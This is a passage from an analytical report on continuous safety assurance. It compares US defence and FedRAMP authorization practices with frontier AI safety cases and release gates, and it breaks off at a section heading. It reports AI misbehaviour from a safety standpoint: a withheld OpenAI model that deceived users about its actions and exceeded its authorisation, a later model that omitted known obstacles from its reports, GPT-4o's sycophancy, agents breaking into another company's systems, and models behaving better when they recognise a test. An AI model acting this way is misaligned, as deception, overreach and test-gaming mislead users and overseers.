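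Another requirement resembles the staleness algorithm. The team keeps a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in each product, and has to explain how it uses these lists when someone publishes a new vulnerability. If a widely used library has a flaw, the team can look up which products contain it, even though none of their files has changed.

People still decide whether to approve a request. Under the memo, the authorizing official and the security chief of the relevant part of the department present the request and its evidence to the security chief of the whole department, who approves or rejects it. An Army policy reposted by the U.S. Army (2024) gives this decision to the Army's chief information officer. The policy also defines a pipeline as tools that implement control gates and enforce thresholds, much like the coding assistant's release gate.

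A cATO has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it for poor security, a change in how much risk it will accept, or an incident caused by careless practice. When monitoring detects a problem, a cyber defence team and the control assessor investigate. If the problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, they can start a review, after which the security chief may revoke the cATO. With the earlier authorizing official's approval, the system then returns to its ordinary ATO, so it can keep operating but the team can no longer update it continuously.

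### Later reforms in the department

The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, the replacement announced in September 2025, has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments across systems. The Department of War said it was implementing the construct, but in February 2026 Federal News Network reported that the department had not yet released its update to the Risk Management Framework. In July 2026 the department still listed the 2022 memo and the evaluation criteria in its official library, so these older cATO documents remained the detailed public guidance.

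The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, set more binding rules. It requires all software on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process and its security. Authorizing officials are to accept this standard evidence from one another instead of repeating assessments. The chief information officer still has to define and maintain the evidence formats, and parts of the department can apply for exceptions. The instruction also requires periodic, independent government tests to validate the automated findings and explore ways to attack the system.

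The instruction also requires the responsible part of the department to define measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, confirm satisfactory results before deployment and monitor them in operation. Developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

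The department has also scaled back plans for independent checking outside cATO. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that it suspended a plan to require third-party certification of its contractors' cybersecurity but kept self-assessments. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who ordered the suspension, also approved the September instruction. She was chosen as acting White House cyber director in November 2026, and it was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*).

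### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. FedRAMP (2025) described its traditional review as onerous and based on paperwork. Its new route, FedRAMP 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security result or practice that a provider must maintain. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists 56 indicators for services where a breach would do limited damage ("Low") and 61 for the next level ("Moderate").

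For each indicator, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* require the provider to record:

- which resources the check covers
- how a machine checks them, and how often
- how people check them, and how often
- whether the provider has implemented the indicator.

The format leaves room for judgement because a provider can explain why machine or human checking does not apply. One indicator calls for persistent review of whether security training is effective. A program can confirm every day that all 300 employees have completed a course, but this does not show whether they learned anything, and a high completion rate could make ineffective training look effective.

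Indicators change as well. When FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026, the training indicator corresponded to 11 controls in NIST's catalogue. FedRAMP added eight more to that indicator on 13 October, including some on incident response, according to its *Key Security Indicators* (2026). A provider's evidence could therefore become incomplete even if its training stayed the same, so an evidence record needs to include the version of the requirement as well as the version of the system.

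By late 2026, 20x had moved from pilots into these general rules. According to Knox Systems, adopting the rules was optional from 4 July 2026 and becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027. The rules cover both 20x and the older route. Under a related requirement, existing participants in the older route had until 30 September 2026 to supply machine-readable packages.

### Evidence on speed, adoption and data quality

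Most of the favourable evidence comes from the programmes themselves or from vendors. In the first pilot, FedRAMP offered a 12-month authorization at the Low level without requiring an agency sponsor. Platform28's *FedRAMP 20x Complete Guide*, a vendor's page, reports 26 complete submissions and 13 authorizations, the earliest of which took less than eight weeks. FedRAMP (2026) reports that it received 14 qualifying submissions for the second pilot, at the Moderate level, and issued the first authorizations on 6 March 2026, about 15 weeks after the pilot opened.

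These figures show that the new route works for some providers, but not how much time automation saves. The first pilot took cloud-native services at the lowest level, and the second admitted only services that had succeeded earlier and certain priority services. FedRAMP had also changed the older route shortly before, moving nearly all its staff to the backlog. Its board let final reviews focus on whether agencies had the information to judge the risk, instead of on eliminating all risk. More staff and a less demanding review would shorten waiting times even without automation. The figures also do not measure whether services approved through 20x have fewer breaches.

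There is even less public evidence on cATO. The Department of Defense's software plan for 2025–26 included a task to increase the use of cATO, which suggests officials thought too few systems had one. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 instruction gives the number of systems that hold a cATO or have lost one.

Independent auditors have found more basic problems. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how three civilian agencies used the government's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which supplies tools for monitoring networks. The tools did not give an accurate count of the hardware on the agencies' networks, partly because contractors had not always provided unique identifiers for each device. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings with federal benchmarks. GAO's findings are now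 six years old, but the problem doesn't depend on the age of the tools. If an agency has 1,000 machines and its inventory lists 900, a dashboard might show that 99% pass when only 891 machines, or 89% of the total, have passed. The 100 missing machines may well be the worst maintained.

More recent evidence from the Defense Department is similar. Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system as modernization gaps persist* describes a November 2026 request for proposals in which the department's IT agency listed faults in the existing access-control system. The system links six isolated user directories and doesn't automatically check whether someone has gained conflicting privileges in different applications, such as the power both to approve a payment and to reconcile the accounts. The agency has a reason to stress these faults because it wants money for a replacement, but the department's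 operational testing office, which has no such reason, separately reported that the agency had not funded operational testing of its identity management in fiscal year 2025.

Ryan McArthur, a senior technology official at the Pentagon, made the same point about order in December 2026. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*, he complained about having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets" and said, "I can't automate chaos." AI developers could have the same trouble if nobody has a complete list of the coding assistant's deployed prompts, tools and filters, because the pipeline will report only on the versions it has been set up to track.

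### What carries over to AI safety

The account check has a definite right answer, so any competent program would find the same two accounts. It covers all 412 accounts, so there is no sampling error. The coding assistant's main claim has neither advantage, because it rests on a sample of requests and a grader's judgement.

Security teams also have a catalogue of safeguards that engineers understand fairly well. For example, disabling an unused account reliably stops anyone from signing in with it. There is no comparable list of safeguards for language models that a developer could complete and then know that the model would refuse malware requests. An AI version of the Key Security Indicators would probably contain many statements such as "a red team tests each release", so it would share the weakness of a checklist.

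Cybersecurity faces unforeseen inputs too, since attackers look for flaws that nobody has catalogued. This is why the cATO criteria require penetration tests and the 2026 instruction keeps independent government testing. Passing the configuration checks is therefore only part of the case. But flaws in code are usually easier to fix than flaws in a model. Engineers can usually locate a faulty line, correct it and use the bill of materials to find other products that contain it. Retraining a model against a jailbreak may stop the known wording but leave many variations that still work.

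Reusing evidence is also riskier. An application can inherit many controls from the platform that hosts it, because the locks on the data centre work the same way for every customer. The coding assistant's developer could therefore reuse a hosting company's evidence about physical security, but not the model supplier's refusal rate, which doesn't cover the developer's own system prompt, tools and filter. The refusal rate could still help the developer choose a model.

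The formats and records of origin transfer well to AI safety cases. A safety claim could go through the same chain as the account control. The catalogue would contain the claim with its limit left blank, the profile for this product would set the limit at 1%, and a test plan, a result and a repair task would follow. A stricter customer could set 0.5% without rewriting the argument, and the pipeline would have a record of which result to compare with the new limit. Signed evidence records fit into this chain without much change.

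Bondi also wants to know how quickly her teams can detect an intruder, remove them and return to normal. A useful equivalent for the coding assistant would be the time it takes to discover a new jailbreak, block it and restore normal service. Regular drills could measure these times directly, even though the rate of undiscovered jailbreaks remains unknown.

AI developers should also copy the practice of naming the person who decides, partly because rigid gates can do harm. Kroger complains that officials reject improvements for missing a standard that the system in use doesn't meet either. If the old build has 100 vulnerabilities and the new one has 90, rejecting the new build leaves the worse one running, though the count could mislead if one of the 90 is new and serious. The coding assistant's gate could cause the same problem. Suppose a new jailbreak raises compliance in the current release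 to 3%, and an emergency fix lowers it to 1.4%. The gate would block the fix because 1.4% exceeds the 1% limit. A named official could approve the fix for a week, on the record, while engineers work on a better one.

Revocable approval needs more adaptation for AI. A team that loses its cATO can no longer release continuous updates, but its existing system keeps running. That is reasonable when the main worry is the next change, but with an AI system, the version already in service may be causing harm. The developer therefore needs separate powers to suspend automatic releases and to withdraw the product, with someone on call who can use each.

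An approval with no expiry date would also be a poor fit for the coding assistant. The Defense Department can justify one if its monitoring detects a loss of security soon after it happens, but the coding assistant's monitoring may miss much of the harm. Even if every automated check passes, the assistant's approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless people review the argument again.

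## Current practice at frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now release new versions within weeks of each other, so their safety arguments go out of date quickly. Most public information about how they deal with this comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI has published several accounts since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

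### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL trains a model by rewarding the results that developers want. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather "more evidence of alignment" (that the model acts as its developers intend), as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

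On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into established practice.

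The guidelines ask for several kinds of evidence. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check the training data, and wants graders adjusted to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn rewards. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds alignment tests, worst-case stress tests and analysis of earlier runs to the list. Staff should also hold "pre-mortems", in which people argue in advance about how the run could go wrong, similar to a search for defeaters.

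The guidelines describe three checks that can block or pause a training run. Developers should set thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the model exceeds them. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve the run. Once training starts, an alert from live monitoring should be able to pause it automatically.

Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but doubts that they amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, and he wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. His doubt seems justified, because the guidelines mostly name safeguards and duties, which makes them closer to a checklist than to an argument.

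The guidelines cover only RL training. However, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI said in November that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI therefore uses "safety case" for both a distant ideal and a document that its researchers need to run a job. The link shows that somebody approved the document. It would be more useful if the approval also lapsed when the model or its tools changed, but Raj describes no such check.

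### Reviews at three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table combines that account with OpenAI's other publications from 2025 and 2026.

| Stage | Main evidence | What can stop progress |
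|---|---|---|
| Research | Alignment results from training, tests of the isolated environment | A missing approval, a blocking threshold, an alert during the run |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests, monitoring of staff use | A failed review, new kinds of failure in use |
| External deployment | Tests for misuse and misalignment, capability assessments, some outside testing | A failed review, inadequate safeguards, a regression |

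The risks grow at the second stage because staff can give the model access to the wider internet, internal messages and company code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring and less on isolation. It says asking for stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence in them.

Internal use can also reveal gaps in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Monitoring should feed back into a safety case in this way, although here people noticed the problem and decided what to test next.

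People also make the final decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it adopted in April 2025 for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the risk before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Reaching either level does not by itself stop a release, so whether a model is released depends largely on what the leaders accept as sufficient. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework to cover training and deployment together.

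OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models used externally and, for some risks, to models used internally. The reviews during research therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own policy.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its test results.

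Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorisation, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

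The public record is thin compared with what a release gate would store.

| Item | Public information on GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| Properties that regressed | Honesty about its own actions, staying within authorised scope |
| Previous version | GPT-6 Astra |
| Size of the regression | No figures in the press accounts |
| Test set, sample size and grader | No details in the press accounts |
| Limit or margin | No figures in the press accounts |
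| Who decided | OpenAI as a company, with no person or committee named |
| Result | Release cancelled, base model kept for further training |

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra between 7 October and 9 November. It does list safety documents for related models: an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, so the results that stop a release are the least likely to become public, though they would be the most useful for judging whether a release gate works.

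OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already provided a baseline for such a comparison. It has sections on whether the model deceives users about coding work, how it behaves when a search tool breaks, and whether it obeys restrictions. If OpenAI had published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, outsiders could have seen how large the regressions were.

The next release shows why the missing margin matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after spending nearly two months on stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

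That is close to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The regression may have been much smaller this time, or OpenAI may have considered it less serious than the earlier model's behaviour. Without a published margin, outsiders can't tell. If OpenAI compares its next model only with GPT-6.2 Astra, the less complete reporting becomes the new baseline.

### Updating and tracing the published documents

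Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish safety assessments, but different events prompt new ones. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) compares the three companies' policies from that year. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, became involved in high-risk cases. Google DeepMind's internal councils reviewed its response plan when a model reached an alert threshold for a dangerous capability.

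Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which it publishes alongside system cards for new models. More recently, it told the news site Axios that it had postponed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of a model's training, to strengthen safety. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the Axios report, adds that Anthropic had suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Anthropic says its risk management begins in training and covers internal use, because keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

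New models and capability thresholds are sensible triggers for revisiting a safety case, but they are much coarser than the fingerprints in an evidence record. A developer can edit a system prompt or loosen a filter without releasing a new model or crossing a threshold. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found the boundary of the "AI model" unclear, so the safety case would not settle whether such an edit calls for new evidence.

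A reader can trace some claims to a dated document. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a publication date, a change log and a separate web address for each section, so a safety case could cite a section such as "Blocker Deception" directly. However, the date and change log show when the document was published and edited, not when the product changed. A reader would need a full evidence record to find out whether a result still applies.

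The card also leaves readers to reconcile conflicting results. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's tests of biological risks suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions. In a structured argument, the developer would record why it gave one result more weight than another.

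None of the three companies appears to have published a safety case as structured data, though they may have such files internally. Outsiders therefore cannot run even a simple query, such as listing the claims that depend on a particular test.

### What outsiders have checked

Outside evaluators have tested some of these models, but testing a model doesn't establish that the developer's reviews work as described. On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors who will examine more of its internal work, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

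- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI describes this work as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo's part already resembles a small safety case. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim would become outdated for a different reason. For example, a new training run would cast doubt on the first,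 while the third needs new evidence as long as staff use the models.

Apollo's six-person team has four months to complete its assessment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks apart, so a newer version could easily replace the one Apollo starts with before the assessment ends. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

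Some outside researchers consider the assessors' access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors had not yet issued their reports when OpenAI announced the program, so the evidence for its three-stage reviews was mainly its own description of them.

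### From documents to an argument that updates

Researchers have proposed more structure for safety cases than the developers have published. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and connect them to continuous evaluation. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a template that compares two versions might contain the claim "the new version omits known obstacles no more than {margin} more often than {previous version}". The developer would still have to choose the margin and justify it, but a blank would show that it had not done so.

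People can also write a safety case template without understanding what a safety case is for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how frontier AI has adopted safety cases and calls for rethinking the foundations. It starts from the traditional definition, under which a safety case supports a decision to deploy. OpenAI's September guidelines don't meet this definition because they stop before deployment. A system card gives evidence about a released model but need not argue that the evidence is enough.

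OpenAI has some parts of a continuous assurance pipeline, including repeated tests, live monitoring, and a rule that links research jobs to approved documents, but it has not publicly described an automatic connection between them. Frontier developers instead say that staff prepare an assessment for a new model or training run, and leaders decide whether it is good enough. Developers could start to close this gap with a single claim, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's honesty about obstacles. They could publish a signed evidence record, the margin, and the previous version's result, then update all three whenever the released product changes.

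## How a passing pipeline can mislead

For at least four reasons, a new version of the coding assistant could be unsafe even if it passes every test, none of its evidence is stale and the status page is green.

- The test does not measure the hazard. The assistant refuses all 2,000 test requests, but none of them splits the malware across several files.
- The checking software is faulty. An updated grader stores its verdicts under a new field name, while the release gate still reads the old field and counts zero failures.
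- People optimise the indicator. Engineers adjust the system prompt until the failure count drops, and the assistant still complies with slightly different requests.
- People stop looking because the system is usually right. The last 50 passes were correct, so the reviewer approves the 51st without opening the report.

Four well-documented cases show these failures, often in combination. In three of them, the main account comes from the company responsible.

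### A launch that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

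OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

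None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had also trained the model towards a measure that it later used in testing. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests included the same kind of rating among their metrics, so a flattering model could do well on both. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a pipeline that tested changes separately and then merged them could have missed the problem too.

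The testers did notice something, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in live use, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This is reasonable, but testers probably also feel that many harmless updates are slightly off. A developer that wants to give weight to such judgements should record them before each launch and later check how often they were right.

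### Faults too small for the evaluations

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models.

- From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and two days later the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour.
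- A faulty setting on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- New code for choosing words exposed a fault in a compiler, which could drop the most likely word from consideration. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding this second fault.

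Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation until late in the month. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

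Here again, the tests did not measure the hazard. Anthropic describes lower quality rather than a loss of safety, but a safety test could miss this kind of fault just as easily. Suppose the coding assistant's compliance with harmful requests rises from 0.45% to 5% on misconfigured servers. If those servers handle 0.8% of requests, a run of 2,000 would average 9.7 failures instead of 9. If they handle 16%, it would average about 24. The first increase would be undetectable, although some users would reach the faulty servers repeatedly. In Anthropic's case, routing tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, and about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

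The staleness algorithm would not have helped either, because the coding assistant's evidence record has no fingerprint for the compiler or the load balancer. The developer could add the compiler version, but the routing changes too often to record this way. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on its production systems is therefore the better remedy for routing.

### A validator with the wrong expectation

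CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update that put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already loaded it had crashed.

The file contained patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition of this kind of pattern listed 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator, which checks each file before release, used the definition's figure of 21. Every earlier pattern had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last position, so the software had never read a 21st value. One of the new patterns required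 a specific value there. The validator passed it, the software read past the end of its input list, and Windows crashed.

The checking software was faulty, and the tests were too narrow. Engineers had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, and every pattern in them had the same wildcard.

People had also stopped looking closely. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the file: a stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and earlier successful releases. None of those four releases had used the 21st input, so their success didn't show whether a pattern that used it would work.

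CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, starting with its own computers, but did not do this for these pattern files, which it classed as configuration data. An AI developer could make the same distinction between a new model and a new system prompt, and test only the model thoroughly. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for the pattern files, a test of every new pattern, and a test with a specific value in every field. It also hired two outside firms to review its code.

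### A safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry published its findings as *The Nimrod Review*. The aircraft had a recent safety case. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the *London Review of Books*.

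Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced writing it to the aircraft's manufacturer. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base took no part, and few of them knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were not properly closed or mitigated. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.

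Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had stopped looking for danger, and finishing the safety case had replaced safety as the goal. The summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the safety case a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

A program could have listed the open risks in seconds, provided that engineers had recorded them honestly. But software can also make this failure worse. Haddon-Cave complains that auditors examined the process of producing safety cases and not their substance. He cites a witness at an earlier rail inquiry who said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. A pipeline that confirms a signature is valid and a report is recent does the same kind of audit faster. Haddon-Cave is also wary of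 GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, because people take comfort from their complexity. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants them to be shorter and written in-house. He would also rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency is when people who supervise an automated system check it less because it is usually right. Automation bias is the related tendency to give too much weight to an automated recommendation. A reviewer with this bias may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

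In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. In a well-known 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. The volunteers had to step in when the software missed a fault. Those whose software had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose software alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

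A release reviewer works in roughly the conditions that produced complacency, with a steady system and plenty of other work. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams as well as individuals, so a second approver who sees the same passing results may add little.

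In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely.

More recent studies have found automation bias with AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73%, against 85% for those with unaltered advice.

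These tasks only partly resemble release decisions. The participants made quick decisions, mostly alone, about cases with a known answer. A release team usually has more time, a written report and colleagues who may object, which should help. But bad releases are rarer than the errors in these experiments, and a reviewer who misses one may never find out. If 2 of 200 versions are unsafe, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time. The experiments are a good reason to expect reviewers to miss faults, but they can't show how often the coding assistant's reviewers will do so.

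### Models that recognise a test

A pass is also weaker evidence for a safety case if the model behaves differently under test. A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it would with real users.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. The score is the probability of ranking a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

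Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding a breach of its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

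For the coding assistant, suppose the model recognises 80% of the test requests as tests and refuses all of them, but complies with 2.25% of the rest. The measured rate is

0.2 × 2.25% = 0.45%

If the model never mistakes real requests for tests, the rate among users is 2.25%, five times the measured rate and more than twice the 1% limit. More test requests would not reveal this. Copying the requests from real traffic might not reveal it either, because a model could recognise an artificial file system or an unusually tidy project.

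Developers can make tests more realistic and count how often a model mentions being tested. The count is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. If the count falls from one version to the next, the new model may be recognising fewer tests or mentioning them less. The safety case should therefore include a comparison of test results with behaviour in live use wherever the developer can observe it.

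### Planting faults to test the pipeline

The most direct way to test whether a pipeline catches faults is to introduce some deliberately. The coding assistant's developer could make test copies with a loosened filter, a deleted safety instruction or an evidence record that names the wrong model, then count how many the pipeline blocks.

Suppose a pipeline blocks 45 of 50 faults planted by the developer. The detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that were planted. If all 50 were loosened filters, the result would not show how well the pipeline detects sycophancy. Fifty small variations on one setting would also count as far fewer than 50 independent trials.

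The detection rate can be used to estimate roughly how many real faults the pipeline misses. If it caught 18 real faults last year, and real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 18 / 0.9 = 20 in total, so it missed about two. Using the ends of the interval for the detection rate gives a range of about one to five. The true number is probably higher, because real incidents often involve faults that engineers did not think to plant. The five planted faults that the pipeline missed are worth examining individually, since each may point to a missing test or a broken check.

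Planted faults also reveal broken checking software. If the release gate reads the wrong field and always counts zero failures, it will pass a copy of the assistant that complies with everything, making the error obvious. CrowdStrike now similarly requires a test with a specific value in every field. Such a test before July 2024 would have exposed the missing 21st input.

Some planted faults should also reach the human reviewers without warning. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The developer needs a separate lock to keep planted versions from reaching users, and must delete the false evidence records afterwards. The 2008 experiment on process control supports exposing people to failures, though it tested this in training, not in daily work. Anthropic's trial similarly tested auditing tools on deliberately sabotaged models. Neither study measured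 whether planted faults reduce unsafe releases.

### Audits, challenge and visible gaps

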